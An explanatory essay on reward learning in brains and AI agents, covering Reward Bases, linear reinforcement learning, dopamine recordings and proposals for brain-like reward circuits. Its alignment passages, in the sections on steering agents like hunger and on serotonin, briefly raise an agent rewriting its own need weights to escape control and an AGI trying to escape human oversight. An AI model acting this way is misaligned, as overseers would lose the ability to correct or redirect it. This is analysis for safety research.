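
The sum is exact when the weights and the policy both stay fixed. Written out in full, with E for the expectation, the value of a state is

$$V(x) = E\Big[\sum_i m_i r_i(x) + \gamma \sum_i m_i r_i(x') + \gamma^2 \sum_i m_i r_i(x'') + \dots\Big]$$

The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, and a constant weight can move outside its expectation. Collecting the terms for each reward type gives

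$$V(x) = \sum_i m_i\, E\big[r_i(x) + \gamma r_i(x') + \gamma^2 r_i(x'') + \dots\big] = \sum_i m_i V_i(x)$$

Suppose an agent finds 4 units of water now and 10 of food on the next step, with a discount factor γ = 0.9, a food weight of 1 and a water weight of 0.5. The water value is 4 and the food value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the total is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 9 = 11. Weighting the rewards before discounting gives the same total, 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. If the agent becomes very thirsty and the water weight rises to 3, the total becomes 3 × 4 + 1 × 9 = 21, and the agent only has to recalculate the weighted sum.

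Millidge and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated 6 × 6-square room with three objects, each giving a different type of reward. An agent wandered at random for 1,000 steps. With all three weights at 1, its separate values added up to the value function an ordinary learner had acquired. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, the same stored values gave a new value map of the room, centred on the first object.

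Only one object was then valuable at a time, and which object was valuable changed between stages. The ordinary learner had to relearn after every change. Reward Bases did about as well as the successor representation, an older method that also adapts to new rewards. The successor representation stores, for every pair of squares, how often an agent starting from one can expect to visit the other, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these numbers by the reward in each square and adding the results gives the value function for any set of rewards.

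Reward Bases needs much less memory than the successor representation. For 36 squares, the successor representation stores 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers and Reward Bases stores 36 × 3 = 108. With 10,000 squares, the figures would be 100 million and 30,000. However, Reward Bases can adapt only to new mixtures of the three reward types it learned, while the successor representation can handle a reward that appears in any square.

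### Nineteen neurons from one monkey

A brain that keeps separate values needs separate prediction errors to train them, so some dopamine neurons should respond more to one type of reward than to another. Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published experiment that could test this. Armin Lak and others recorded 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey while it looked at pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. The monkey's earlier choices showed that it liked the largest portions of juice and banana best.

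The correlation between the neurons' responses to those two pictures was close to zero and slightly negative. If every dopamine neuron signalled the same overall error, both pictures should have excited all the neurons, and the neurons that responded most to one should have responded most to the other. Two neurons clearly reduced their firing when the monkey saw the picture for the large banana portion. In 7 of the 19 neurons, the effect of value on firing depended significantly on the type of reward. None of 1,000 random shuffles of the reward types produced as many as seven such neurons.

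All 19 neurons responded more to more valuable rewards, and most carried a mixture of food and drink signals. This does not support the simplest version of the model, in which one set of neurons handles food and another handles drink. To test whether mixed signals could still teach separate values, Millidge and colleagues simulated a small network with 10 dopamine neurons, each carrying a random blend of the errors for juice and banana. The network learned the right values for all five pictures. The scheme can therefore work for a task with five situations and two rewards, but data from one monkey are weak evidence about brains in general.

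The recordings also provide no evidence about need weights, because the monkey wanted both foods throughout. In another experiment, researchers fed rats one reward until they were full, then measured dopamine when a lever for that reward appeared. The response was lower than for the other reward even on the first trial, before the rats had received any more of the unwanted one. Reward Bases reproduces this pattern, although the simulation fitted two need weights to eight measurements. Rats have also been full before, and Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that an animal may already know from experience what food is like on a full stomach, so salt shortage is a cleaner test. The model's simulation of the salt experiment used a need weight of −1 in training and 0.5 after depletion, and the researchers chose 0.5 to match the rats' behaviour.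 This shows that the model can produce the jump, but the simulation did not predict the jump's size.

### A rival explanation of the salt experiment

Dayan and Berridge think instead that the lever makes the rats expect a salty taste, and that the brain then works out what that taste is worth in the body's present state. They call this model-based, meaning that the animal uses knowledge of what leads to what instead of a stored value. Millidge and colleagues accept that brains also do this but think it isn't needed to explain the rats' behaviour, because even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to hunger and thirst.

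The two explanations are more alike than their labels suggest, since both involve storing information about salt separately from whether salt is good. They make different predictions about cues further from the reward. In Reward Bases, prediction errors pass the expected amount of salt back along a chain of cues, so a change in need should affect an early cue as directly as a late one. Studies reviewed by Dayan and Berridge found that cues linked directly to a food lose their appeal as soon as the food loses its value, while cues that only signal those cues change less. This is only partial evidence against Reward Bases as a full account, because researchers often devalue a food by pairing it with illness, which is not a change in need.

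Learned actions are a bigger problem for building agents this way. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier studies in which rats had learned to work for salt. When first deprived of salt, those rats did not work harder for it until they had tasted it again. Other studies did find that salt-deprived rats pressed more on a lever with a distinctive link to salt. The instant change is therefore well established for cues that attract an animal, but much less so for learned actions.

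### Where the sum breaks down

The proof holds for one policy, but an agent whose needs change should change its policy too. Suppose three routes lead from a junction. One gives 1 unit of food and no water, another gives 1 unit of water and no food, and the third gives 0.7 units of each. An agent that needs both equally, with weights of 1, should take the third route, for a total reward of 1.4.

An agent that learns the best it could do for each need separately would value the junction at 2, the sum of 1 unit of food and 1 of water. No route gives that much, because getting the food means giving up the water. At an earlier fork, the agent would turn down a guaranteed 1.6 to reach the junction, which is actually worth 1.4.

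Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, give a similar example, a two-step choice between juices. The correct values for going left and right are 3.5 and 4.5, but adding the best values found separately for each reward signal gives 5 for both, so the agent picks at random.

Reward Bases avoids this mistake by learning the value of what the agent actually does, but this causes a different mistake. A hungry agent that always takes the food route learns that the junction leads to 1 unit of food and 0 of water. When it becomes thirsty, the sum gives the junction a value of 0, although the water route is still available. Mahajan and Seymour simulated a similar learner while its priorities kept switching between two juices. As it pursued one juice, its stored value for the other deteriorated, because it was updating that value from behaviour aimed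 at the first. Millidge and colleagues had noticed that their agent needed some retraining after each switch in the room task, and attributed this to limited experience. Another part of the reason is probably that the learned values depend on the agent's policy.

The proof also assumes the need weights stay constant. A route past ten meals gets ten times the value of a route past one, though two meals might be enough to fill the agent. This assumption matters more the further ahead the agent looks.

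Rewards outside the learned set get no value. If someone adds a fourth type of object to the room, no choice of weights for the first three will send the agent to it. Animals may get by with a short list, since the needs that vary are familiar ones such as hunger, thirst and tiredness. But the designer of a general-purpose agent would have to know in advance every type of outcome that anyone might care about.

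Brains may also depart from the version of the model that transfers best. In one study, animals that learned a cue for food while they were full later showed dopamine responses as if they had never learned it. To match such findings, Millidge and colleagues multiply each prediction error by its need weight, which works out as

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha\, m_i^2\, \delta_i$$

With a weight of 0.5 the agent learns at a quarter of the usual speed, and with a weight of 0 it does not learn. An agent that learns about water only when thirsty will know little about water when it first becomes thirsty. Engineers can leave out this link between need and learning speed, and the researchers note that learning about everything all the time is best if using memory and energy carries no penalty.

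### Better ways to combine values

Successor features deal with changes of policy by recording how much of each type of reward the agent can expect under each of several policies. For a single policy, these are the same numbers that Reward Bases stores. When needs change, the agent applies the new weights to the expected rewards for every policy and, at each step, takes the action with the highest value under any of them. If the stored numbers are accurate, the agent does at least as well as the best of its old policies.

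Suppose the agent at the three routes has stored a food policy and a water policy. It also has the rewards for each route, so it chooses the third route when it reaches the junction. At the earlier fork, however, it values the junction at 1, the most that either old policy would earn there. It would therefore take a guaranteed reward of 1.2 over going to the junction, where it could earn 1.4. This error is safer than the earlier one because the agent may underestimate the reward for a new combination of goals, but it does not pursue a reward that no route provides. Storing more policies reduces the error but uses more memory.

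Linear reinforcement learning, which Emo Todorov and collaborators developed from about 2007, changes the problem so that values combine exactly. The agent has a default policy, such as choosing at random, and pays a penalty for departing from it. A number τ sets the size of the penalty. The value of a state is no longer the value of its best action but a "soft" maximum over all the actions:

$$V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \pi_d(a)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$$

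Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and π_d(a) is the probability of that action under the default policy. When τ is small, V is close to the value of the best action. When τ is large, it is close to the average. The ordinary maximum is what stopped the separately best values from adding up. With the soft maximum, the exponentials of the values do add up, and the values for separate goals combine as

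$$Q_c = \tau \log \sum_i w_i\, e^{Q_i/\tau}$$

where wᵢ is the weight on goal i, the weights sum to 1, and Q_c is the value for the combined goal. The result is exact for tasks that differ only in what the end point pays, with the same costs along the way.

Mahajan and Seymour, in a preprint first posted in October 2025, propose that the dopamine system works like this. Their learner keeps a soft value function for each type of reward and updates each one towards the best behaviour for that reward, whatever the agent is doing at the time. This prevents the deterioration they saw with the juices. They tested the learner in a simulated building with four rooms and three goals, where the valuable goal changed every 1,000 episodes. The learner collected more reward than the successor representation and several learners with separate value functions. When an earlier goal became valuable again,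 the successor representation took orders of magnitude more steps to reach it, because its stored expectations reflected how the agent had behaved while pursuing a different goal.

The catch is in what the combined goal means. The formula blends the rewards with the same soft maximum as the values, so the agent does not maximise their weighted sum. The three routes show the difference, with equal weights of 0.5 and a default policy of choosing at random:

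| Route (food, water) | Weighted sum | Soft value, τ = 0.1 | Soft value, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With τ = 0.1, the agent prefers a route that fully satisfies one need and takes the balanced route only about 5% of the time. With τ = 1, it ranks the balanced route highest but takes it only 35% of the time, barely more than chance, because the penalty for departing from random choice is so large. Exact composition therefore works better for an agent that wants either food or water than for one that wants some of each. Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge that the soft maximum fits people poorly when they are explicitly trying to maximise a weighted sum. They also tried adding the soft values directly. This is only approximately right, but it still beat adding ordinary best values.

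### Can people steer an agent the way hunger does?

In 2023, Beren Millidge, lead author of the Reward Bases work, drew a lesson for AI alignment from these mechanisms. A hungry animal looks for food, eats, and stops looking once it is full. Circuits in the hypothalamus, a small brain region that monitors the body, run this loop with fairly simple rules, and they redirect a much larger learned system many times a day. Insects have similar loops, so a simple method must have evolved early on. Millidge concludes that there must be reinforcement learning algorithms that let an outside controller change an agent's goals while it runs, without retraining it or making it incompetent.

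Alignment researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct or redirect it. The operator of such an agent could fix a reward function that turned out to be wrong, or make the agent hold back when it was unsure what people wanted. The agent could also have goals that can be satisfied, as hunger can, instead of quantities to increase without limit. Millidge saw linear reinforcement learning as the likely method and suspected that deep neural networks are close enough to linear for its results to carry over, but called this picture speculative.

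Some critics argued that the salt experiment may not support Millidge's claim, because the rats could have imagined the taste and how it would feel. That would be planning, and would be little evidence about steering a learned policy. Millidge replied that the experiment fits both accounts, but that such a basic response, which deeper brain areas can control alone, seems unlikely to need planning. The studies in which rats did not change their learned actions until they had tasted the salt again weaken this judgement about plausibility.

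Another objection was that changing goals require no special algorithm. An ordinary learner can take hunger as one more input and learn that food is rewarding when the stomach is empty. On this view, a reward function that changes is not really different from a fixed one that depends on the body's state. Millidge accepted that this works for needs the learner has experienced before, but pointed out that the rats had never been short of salt. This matters for alignment because operators would most want to redirect an agent in situations its training had not covered.

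A critic also doubted that goals can always be blended. A driver at a junction may want to turn left or right, but should not steer halfway between the two. Others suggested that the brain commits to one plan and suppresses the alternatives. The weights would then determine which plan the agent follows, and a small change in them could abruptly switch its behaviour.

Millidge also suggested that an agent whose goals can be satisfied has less reason to seek power. A critic cited a theoretical result that agents aiming for "good enough" still tend to seek power, but doubted that the result applies to real systems that people loosely describe this way.

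The most serious objection was that being able to change an agent's goals helps only while someone else controls the agent, and that an agent that becomes independent will pursue whatever goals it then has. The same critic thought humans were a poor model, since people are barely aligned with one another on average. Millidge answered that people are extremely well aligned with their basic drives and rarely choose to go against hunger or thirst. On this account, morality is less reliable because the hypothalamus has no direct drive for it, so people learn it from their culture or build it out of simpler rewards.

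The answer defends the method of control, but the method still depends heavily on having the right drives. Millidge concedes that the control is incomplete even for hunger. People with bulimia get around the control loop by vomiting after meals, and many people would probably remove the loops that limit pleasure if they could edit their own brains. A capable software agent might be able to change its own need weights, whereas animals mostly cannot reach the circuits that set theirs.

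## The case for copying the brain's reward circuits rather than its chemicals

In the prediction-error formula, δ = r + γV(next) − V(now), the agent learns both values, but the reward r has to come from somewhere else. In the monkey experiments the researchers supplied it as juice, and in a video game the designer supplies it as points. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone think the most useful thing AI could take from the brain is whatever produces r. In their view, dopamine only carries a signal, and an animal's goals come from the innate circuits that control the signal's timing and strength.

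### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch. In *Two subsystems*, a post he last revised in January 2026 from his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he assigns more than 90% of the brain to the Learning Subsystem, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its learning rules and overall wiring plan are innate, but its early outputs are random and useless to the animal until experience shapes them.

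The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It holds specific instincts that the genome encodes, such as getting goosebumps when cold. When the body runs short of food, the Steering Subsystem produces hunger and starts rewarding the cortex for finding food. These signals train the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes uses differences in them to explain why people learn social skills and squirrels learn to bury nuts, although their cortices learn in roughly the same way. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he compares this to AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games using a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Swapping the signs would make the same program superhumanly good at losing.

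The Steering Subsystem also needs its own sensory circuits. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects a dark shape growing overhead, often a bird of prey, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The genome couldn't wire this response through the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its categories from experience, and nothing fixes in advance which of its neurons will respond to birds.

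Marblestone gives some evidence for this division in an essay in the magazine Asterisk. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution built detailed instincts into these areas and a fairly generic learning machine elsewhere. But these areas also control breathing, hormones and reflexes, which might need many cell types even if the reward function were simple. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found more direct evidence when it identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company.

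### Is the training signal really neglected?

Marblestone divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two, but that the training signal, the quantity that a system learns to increase or reduce, remains "deeply underexplored". Byrnes has the same complaint about reinforcement learning textbooks. He estimates that a 300-page textbook has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it.

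This is somewhat overstated. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) describes artificial agents that reward themselves for exploring or for gaining control over their surroundings, though mostly in addition to an external reward. One reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that developers of language models already use complex reward functions, in which a second model judges behaviour against a long written specification.

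Byrnes also says that a person can learn to drive in about a week with minimal instruction, whereas teaching an AI took 15 years and $5 billion. Readers objected that the person already has years of experience seeing and moving, and that engineers have spent a century redesigning roads to suit human drivers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people learn faster because they have better rewards.

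### One reward for open-ended thought, many signals for reactions

If innate circuits send the training signals, they could send different signals to different parts of the brain. Byrnes argued in 2021 that the brain uses an overall reward for some jobs and specific teaching signals for others. He now considers practically all the neuroanatomy in that argument at least partly wrong, but he mostly stands by the reasons for having several signals.

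The overall reward is a single number for how well things are going for the animal, counting pain, food, social approval and everything else. It suits decisions that trade one kind of benefit against another, such as whether to go out in the rain or whether to save the cheese for later, because the options need a common scale. No innate circuit could specify the right answer to these decisions. Almost every thought a person has is new in its details, and the brain couldn't hold a separate teaching signal for each possible thought. It can only try thoughts out and reinforce those that lead to good outcomes.

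The brain can learn some responses, such as flinching and salivating, by supervised learning. If something hits an animal on the head, a fixed circuit can detect that the animal should have flinched a moment earlier. If salt reaches the tongue, the animal should already have been salivating. In both cases the brain can send the correct response to the circuit responsible, whereas a reward gives only a score.

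Suppose an animal has 20 possible reactions and must make the right combination of them at a given moment. There are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. With a separate teaching signal for each reaction, the animal could learn which ones were wrong from a single event. With only an overall score, such as 14 out of 20, it would learn that six were wrong but not which six, and it would need many more events to find out. Fast learning matters more to an animal, which may not survive many blows to the head, than to a game-playing program that can lose a million times.

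Byrnes also describes local rewards, which score the work of one part of the brain. He compares them to scoring a spaceship's pilot and gunner separately, so that the gunner doesn't learn bad habits from hits that were due to good flying. Similarly, when young songbirds practise a song they have memorised from an older bird, some of their dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. This kind of signal works well for training the circuit that produces the song, but wouldn't help the bird learn to find food.

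These signals differ from the reward bases of Millidge and colleagues, which have values that add up to guide a choice. The flinch signal trains flinching and is not part of any such sum.

### How an innate circuit can respond to a learned idea

A hardwired reward function would transfer poorly to many of the situations that matter most to people if it responded only to what innate senses detect. For example, people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist. The cortex learns that concept, and the genome can't specify where in the cortex it will be.

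Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each receives input from the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict a particular Steering Subsystem signal, such as one for crying or goosebumps. Connections that help the prediction grow stronger, and the others fade. The predictor sends its forecast to the Steering Subsystem in a form that innate circuits can use. Marblestone reports that Byrnes expects perhaps hundreds or thousands of these predictors, including one that estimates how good a thought is overall. *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (2024), another post in the series, describes how a predictor that forecasts a fraction of a second ahead could, with some extra circuitry, learn that a meal is likely within ten minutes.

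In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains why the forecasts should affect the reward itself. Suppose an innate detector gives a reward of −10 at the sight of a big spider. An ordinary learner that knows a spider is nearby but can't see it might start with a value of −6, because the situation is similar to seeing one. But the hidden spider produces no reward, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate shrinks to about −2 after ten such experiences, and the learner is learning that closing its eyes solves the problem. If the forecast triggers a real negative reward, the fear of hidden spiders lasts.

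The predictor needs some protection from the same process, because its forecasts would fade too if the brain corrected it every time no spider appeared. Byrnes has not resolved the dilemma of when to update such a predictor in artificial agents.

The idea also offers another explanation of the salt-lever experiment. A predictor learns that the lever means salt and passes this prediction to the hypothalamus, which monitors the body's needs and assigns the prediction a positive or negative value. This resembles multiplying a salt value by a need weight, but an innate circuit could combine predictions in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. That flexibility makes the idea harder to test. Marblestone thinks testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

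### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes's main interest is in the innate circuits behind kindness. If people sometimes end up caring about one another, something in the human reward function presumably helps. A version of it might lead an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, to care about people. He proposed a mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and has since divided its effects into four rewards:

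| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Sympathy Reward is pleasure when a friend seems happy and displeasure when a friend seems to suffer. Approval Reward is pleasure when a friend or admired person seems to approve of you or your actions, and displeasure when they seem to disapprove. In Byrnes's account, innate detectors respond to signs of another person, such as a face or a voice, and learned predictors extend the response to people you are only thinking about. A friend-or-enemy setting determines whether the other person's suffering feels bad or good, and bodily arousal, which tracks how important the person seems, determines how strong the feeling is. Roughly, if a friend's distress produces −4, an enemy's might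 produce +4 and an unimportant acquaintance's only −1.

Byrnes traces a lot of behaviour to these rewards. Sympathy makes people want to relieve suffering, but it also gives them a reason to look away, since that ends the unpleasant feeling too. Approval Reward partly counteracts the urge to look away, because people like to imagine others seeing them as compassionate. He attributes status-seeking, obedience to social norms and pride to Approval Reward as well. In pride, people reward themselves by imagining how they look to someone they admire.

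Most of this is conjecture. To Byrnes's knowledge, nobody has identified the neurons for the friend-or-enemy setting, and he thinks they are probably among the hundreds of small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that researchers have not studied. The proposal explains a wide range of behaviour with one circuit, but it is so flexible that it could probably have explained different behaviour too.

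Byrnes's argument that intelligence doesn't bring kindness is more persuasive. He thinks an AGI would need some innate drives, such as curiosity early in training, to become capable. But high-functioning sociopaths understand the world, language and other people while apparently lacking some of the usual social instincts. A developer could therefore build a very capable agent without these instincts and reward it for increasing a company's bank balance. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, made a related point in response to Cameron Berg's *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (2021). A system that learns to predict people well will come to understand what they feel, because this improves its predictions. It can do this without sharing their feelings, so researchers have more to gain from studying how humans come to share each other's feelings.

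Byrnes would copy only some human instincts, leaving out the rewards that concern enemies. A further problem is that sympathy and approval may not stay benign in an agent much more powerful than the people around it.

### Why Byrnes sets serotonin aside

Byrnes gives serotonin almost no place in this programme. He thinks it has many roles in different parts of the brain, none of which matters much for alignment. One reader disagreed, citing the hypothesis that dopamine and serotonin work in opposition, with dopamine driving immediate action and serotonin supporting patience. The reader thought that, in a similar arrangement, serotonin might stop an agent from abandoning its task for something harmful, as happens in addiction.

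Byrnes took no position on whether the hypothesis was true. He argued that it would make no difference, because people can be patient while helping a friend or torturing a victim, and impulsive in pursuit of good or bad goals. The reader accepted that the matter had more to do with rationality than with alignment.

Patience doesn't make an agent's goals good, but it may still affect how dangerous the agent is. Byrnes himself worries that an AGI that cares too much about the future will try to escape human control, and that one that cares too little will do its job badly. In Doya's 2002 scheme, serotonin controls how far ahead an agent looks. An engineer might therefore want that control for safety, even though it contains no information about what is worth pursuing.

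### Are human values innate or learned?

Millidge's *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues that human values are mainly concepts that the cortex learns from language, and that innate drives influence them only loosely. Millidge calls the essay speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects.

Millidge observes that innate rewards are strong when people are hungry or in danger but sparse otherwise, as they are most of the time in rich countries. At those times, people choose actions that fit a learned sense of what they should do, which comes from their culture. The cortex sends signals to the dopamine areas, so a learned concept can produce its own reward and train the rest of the brain to pursue it. This would explain why people can change their values after a conversation or on joining a new culture, even though their innate drives stay the same.

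If this is right, AI developers do not need to copy the brainstem. A model trained on human writing will form concepts of value similar to people's, and developers can then reward it more consistently for acting on them than people are rewarded in everyday life. They can also leave out innate drives that often conflict with the values people profess. Millidge thinks the main uncertainty is whether current training methods reliably attach the reward to the intended concepts.

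Innate rewards play a small but necessary part in Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, which influenced Millidge. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes a person whose reward centre responds to a friend's smile. The reward strengthens the preceding thoughts, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. These thoughts grow into a lasting influence on the person's decisions in similar situations.

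Byrnes argues that because the brain never stops learning, it will unlearn any desire that stops predicting reward. A value acquired from culture would then need continuing support from an innate drive, which Approval Reward could provide. In Millidge's account, people come to care about their values partly because others respond well when they display them. This works only if a good response is rewarding, so the account seems to need something similar. Millidge has since agreed that innate rewards shape adult values significantly, and described the essay as an attempt to emphasise the neglected role of language and society. The practical disagreement is whether an artificial agent needs a copy of the innate social circuits or whether human feedback during training can replace them.

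### Who computes the reward outside the laboratory?

Juechems and Summerfield raise a more basic difficulty, which they call the reward paradox. Reinforcement learning assumes that the environment sends the agent a reward, but outside laboratories and games, the environment provides no such signal. An animal gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and has to work out for itself how good they are.

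The usual answer, and Byrnes's starting point, is that evolution built the reward function into the brain. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for needs such as hunger and fatigue but think it is incomplete. A hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. Evolution can't have anticipated vegetarianism, and a moral attitude is hard to treat as part of the external environment. Byrnes would answer that predictors connect learned ideas to innate rewards. The paradox therefore supports his emphasis on reward circuits, but it also makes his case depend heavily on the predictors.

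Juechems and Summerfield propose instead that the brain stores desired states, or setpoints, and that reward is the progress an action makes towards them. In a simple version with food and water, the distance from the setpoint is

$$D = \sqrt{(10 - \text{food})^2 + (10 - \text{water})^2}$$

where 10 is the desired level of each. An animal with 8 units of food and 4 of water is at a distance of 6.32. Two units of water reduce this to 4.47, a reward of 1.85, while two units of food reduce it only to 6, a reward of 0.32. Once the animal has enough water, drinking more increases the distance and the reward becomes negative. No outside source has to supply any of these numbers.

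They suggest that people also form setpoints for things such as financial stability, moral worth and professional status. This explains how an agent can compute its own reward in an office as well as when looking for water, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the setpoints. An artificial agent would pursue badly chosen setpoints as steadily as good ones.

### What copying dopamine alone would achieve

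These accounts all imply that a dopamine-like error signal alone would not give an agent human values, but they differ on what is missing.

Byrnes and Marblestone think the missing part is the reward, r. An agent with a good prediction error might learn well in many environments, but in each it would pursue whatever reward its designers wrote. They would also expect an agent to need more experience with a single error signal than with separate signals for separate circuits, at least for skills like flinching, where a correct answer is available afterwards. This prediction depends on future AI learning roughly as brains do. Marblestone accepts that if large language models can reach general intelligence without continual learning or a brain-like design, Byrnes's model has little to offer AI safety.

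Juechems and Summerfield think the missing part is the agent's own state. An agent that always gets the same reward for water will keep collecting it long after it has enough. Millidge thinks the missing part is a rich set of human concepts, which language models already have, so a fairly simple reward might be enough.

Byrnes and Millidge make opposite predictions about an agent that learns a value such as honesty and then keeps learning where nobody rewards or punishes it for honesty. On Byrnes's account, honesty should gradually fade unless something like Approval Reward supports it. On Millidge's, it can persist because the agent's own concept of honesty can supply the reward, at least until honesty threatens the agent's basic needs.

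## The argument that context-dependent signals resist general-purpose learning

Dopamine or serotonin can have different effects in different parts of the brain, and even in one place the effect can vary from moment to moment. This is a reason to doubt the assumption behind the proposals described so far, that a signal modelled on a neuromodulator stays useful when an agent's task, surroundings or needs change. An engineer who copies only the signal may leave out whatever made it useful.

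### The argument in four steps

1. A neuromodulator's effect depends on the receptors that detect it, the circuit it reaches and the state of that circuit at the time.
2. The signal alone therefore does not determine which change to a connection would be an improvement.
3. A learner that has only the signal therefore cannot use it well in every context.
4. An engineer who copies the signal therefore gets a mechanism that works in a few contexts, or has to copy much of the surrounding brain as well.

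The complete argument is a reconstruction. Different researchers support different steps, and some who accept the opening step reject the conclusion.

Neuroscientists broadly accept the argument's first step, that a neuromodulator's effect depends on context. Mei and colleagues describe how acetylcholine from the basal forebrain supports learning about threats in the amygdala, spatial learning in the hippocampus and the encoding of cues in the prefrontal cortex. In the spinal cords of mice, dopamine's effect depends on its concentration, according to *A dynamic role for dopamine receptors*, and on how excited the circuit already is, according to *Modulation of Rhythmic Activity in Mammalian Spinal Networks*. One neuromodulator can also gate the action of another, which *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) calls metamodulation.

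Mei and colleagues also describe a "many-to-one" mapping, in which several neuromodulators contribute to one task. This counts against giving each chemical a single job, as Doya did in 2002, but it does not imply that any one signal changes its effect with the context. An engineer could respond by adding a few signals.

Srikanth Ramaswamy and Jie Mei, who co-wrote that paper, draw the opposite conclusion from the same biology. In *BI 131 Sri Ramaswamy and Jie Mei*, an episode of the Brain Inspired podcast, one of them says that "there is no one size fits all for neuromodulatory function" and gives this as a reason to build neuromodulation into deep networks, which in their view lack this variety.

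The first step of the argument supports the second less strongly than it seems to, because a signal can have opposite effects on two cells and still have one meaning. For example, a pulse of dopamine could strengthen connections to cells that make an animal approach and weaken connections to cells that make it stay away. Both effects make approach more likely.

The signal also doesn't have to determine the change alone. In a three-factor rule, traces of recent activity mark which connections should change. Legenstein, Pecevski and Maass (2008) analysed such rules mathematically in *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback*, and predicted that learning with a single reward signal could solve even problems in which it is very hard to tell which connections to change. A fair version of the argument has to show that the signal and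 local activity together are not enough.

The last step has the least support. *Dopaminergic and Cholinergic Modulation of Large Scale Networks in silico Using Snudda*, which describes simulations of brain circuits, warns that a neuromodulator could affect a cell very differently in a circuit than in isolation. That is a good reason to model the whole circuit when trying to reproduce a brain, but an engineer who wants only a useful learning signal may not need to.

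### A surprise in two rooms

A small example can prove the central step. An agent moves between a pantry, where unfamiliar objects are usually food, and a workshop, where they are usually dangerous. In both rooms it sees an unfamiliar object and steps towards it. The neurons for "unfamiliar object" and "approach" are both active, which leaves a trace of 0.5 on the connection between them. The outcome is unexpected in both rooms, so the agent broadcasts a surprise signal of +1.

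Under a three-factor rule, the change in the connection, Δw, is the signal M times the trace e. In the pantry, the change is 1 × 0.5 = +0.5, which correctly makes the agent more likely to approach unfamiliar objects. In the workshop, the change is also +0.5, which makes the agent more likely to approach dangerous objects.

No rule that uses only the activity on both sides of the connection, the connection's current strength and the signal can be right in both rooms. These inputs are the same in both, so the rule gives the same result, but the connection needs to strengthen in the pantry and weaken in the workshop. Adding randomness doesn't help. A rule that strengthens the connection with some probability does so with the same probability in both rooms, so if it is right 90% of the time in the pantry, it is wrong 90% of the time in the workshop.

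The proof depends on the assumptions that the rule's inputs are identical across the rooms and that surprise determines both the direction and the size of learning.

### When one average covers several tasks

A prediction error avoids part of the problem because its sign differs between good and bad outcomes. But it can fail in a similar way if the learner calculates "expected reward" too crudely. Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2010), in *Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, studied rules in which the order and timing of two neurons' electrical pulses set the trace, and a broadcast success signal turns the trace into a lasting change. They showed that the average change has two parts:

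$$\langle \Delta w \rangle = \mathrm{Cov}(S, e) + \langle S \rangle \langle e \rangle$$

Here S is the success signal (the reward minus a baseline), and angle brackets denote averages over many trials. The covariance Cov(S, e) is positive if larger traces tend to go with higher rewards, so it pushes the connection in a useful direction. The other term is a bias unrelated to whether the activity led to the reward, and it disappears if S averages zero.

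Suppose an agent practises two tasks in random order, and its average rewards are 0.8 on an easy task and 0.4 on a hard one. If it keeps one running average for everything, the baseline is 0.6. The success signal then averages +0.2 on the easy task and −0.2 on the hard one. Take a connection whose trace averages 0.5 and whose covariance with the reward is 0.02 on both tasks:

| Baseline | Average change, easy task | Average change, hard task |
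|---|---|---|
| One average for both tasks | 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.08 |
| Separate average for each task | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With the shared average, the rule weakens a connection on the hard task although its activity goes with higher reward.

In simulations by Frémaux and colleagues, five output neurons had to respond to each one-second input pattern with a particular sequence of pulses, and all connections received the same reward signal at the end. A standard version of the learning rule, using a single running average of reward, learned one pattern. When trained on two or more, it ended up performing worse than before training. In one run with two patterns, performance improved for about 4,000 trials while the average rewards for the two patterns happened to be similar. When a small gap opened between them, performance collapsed and did not recover.

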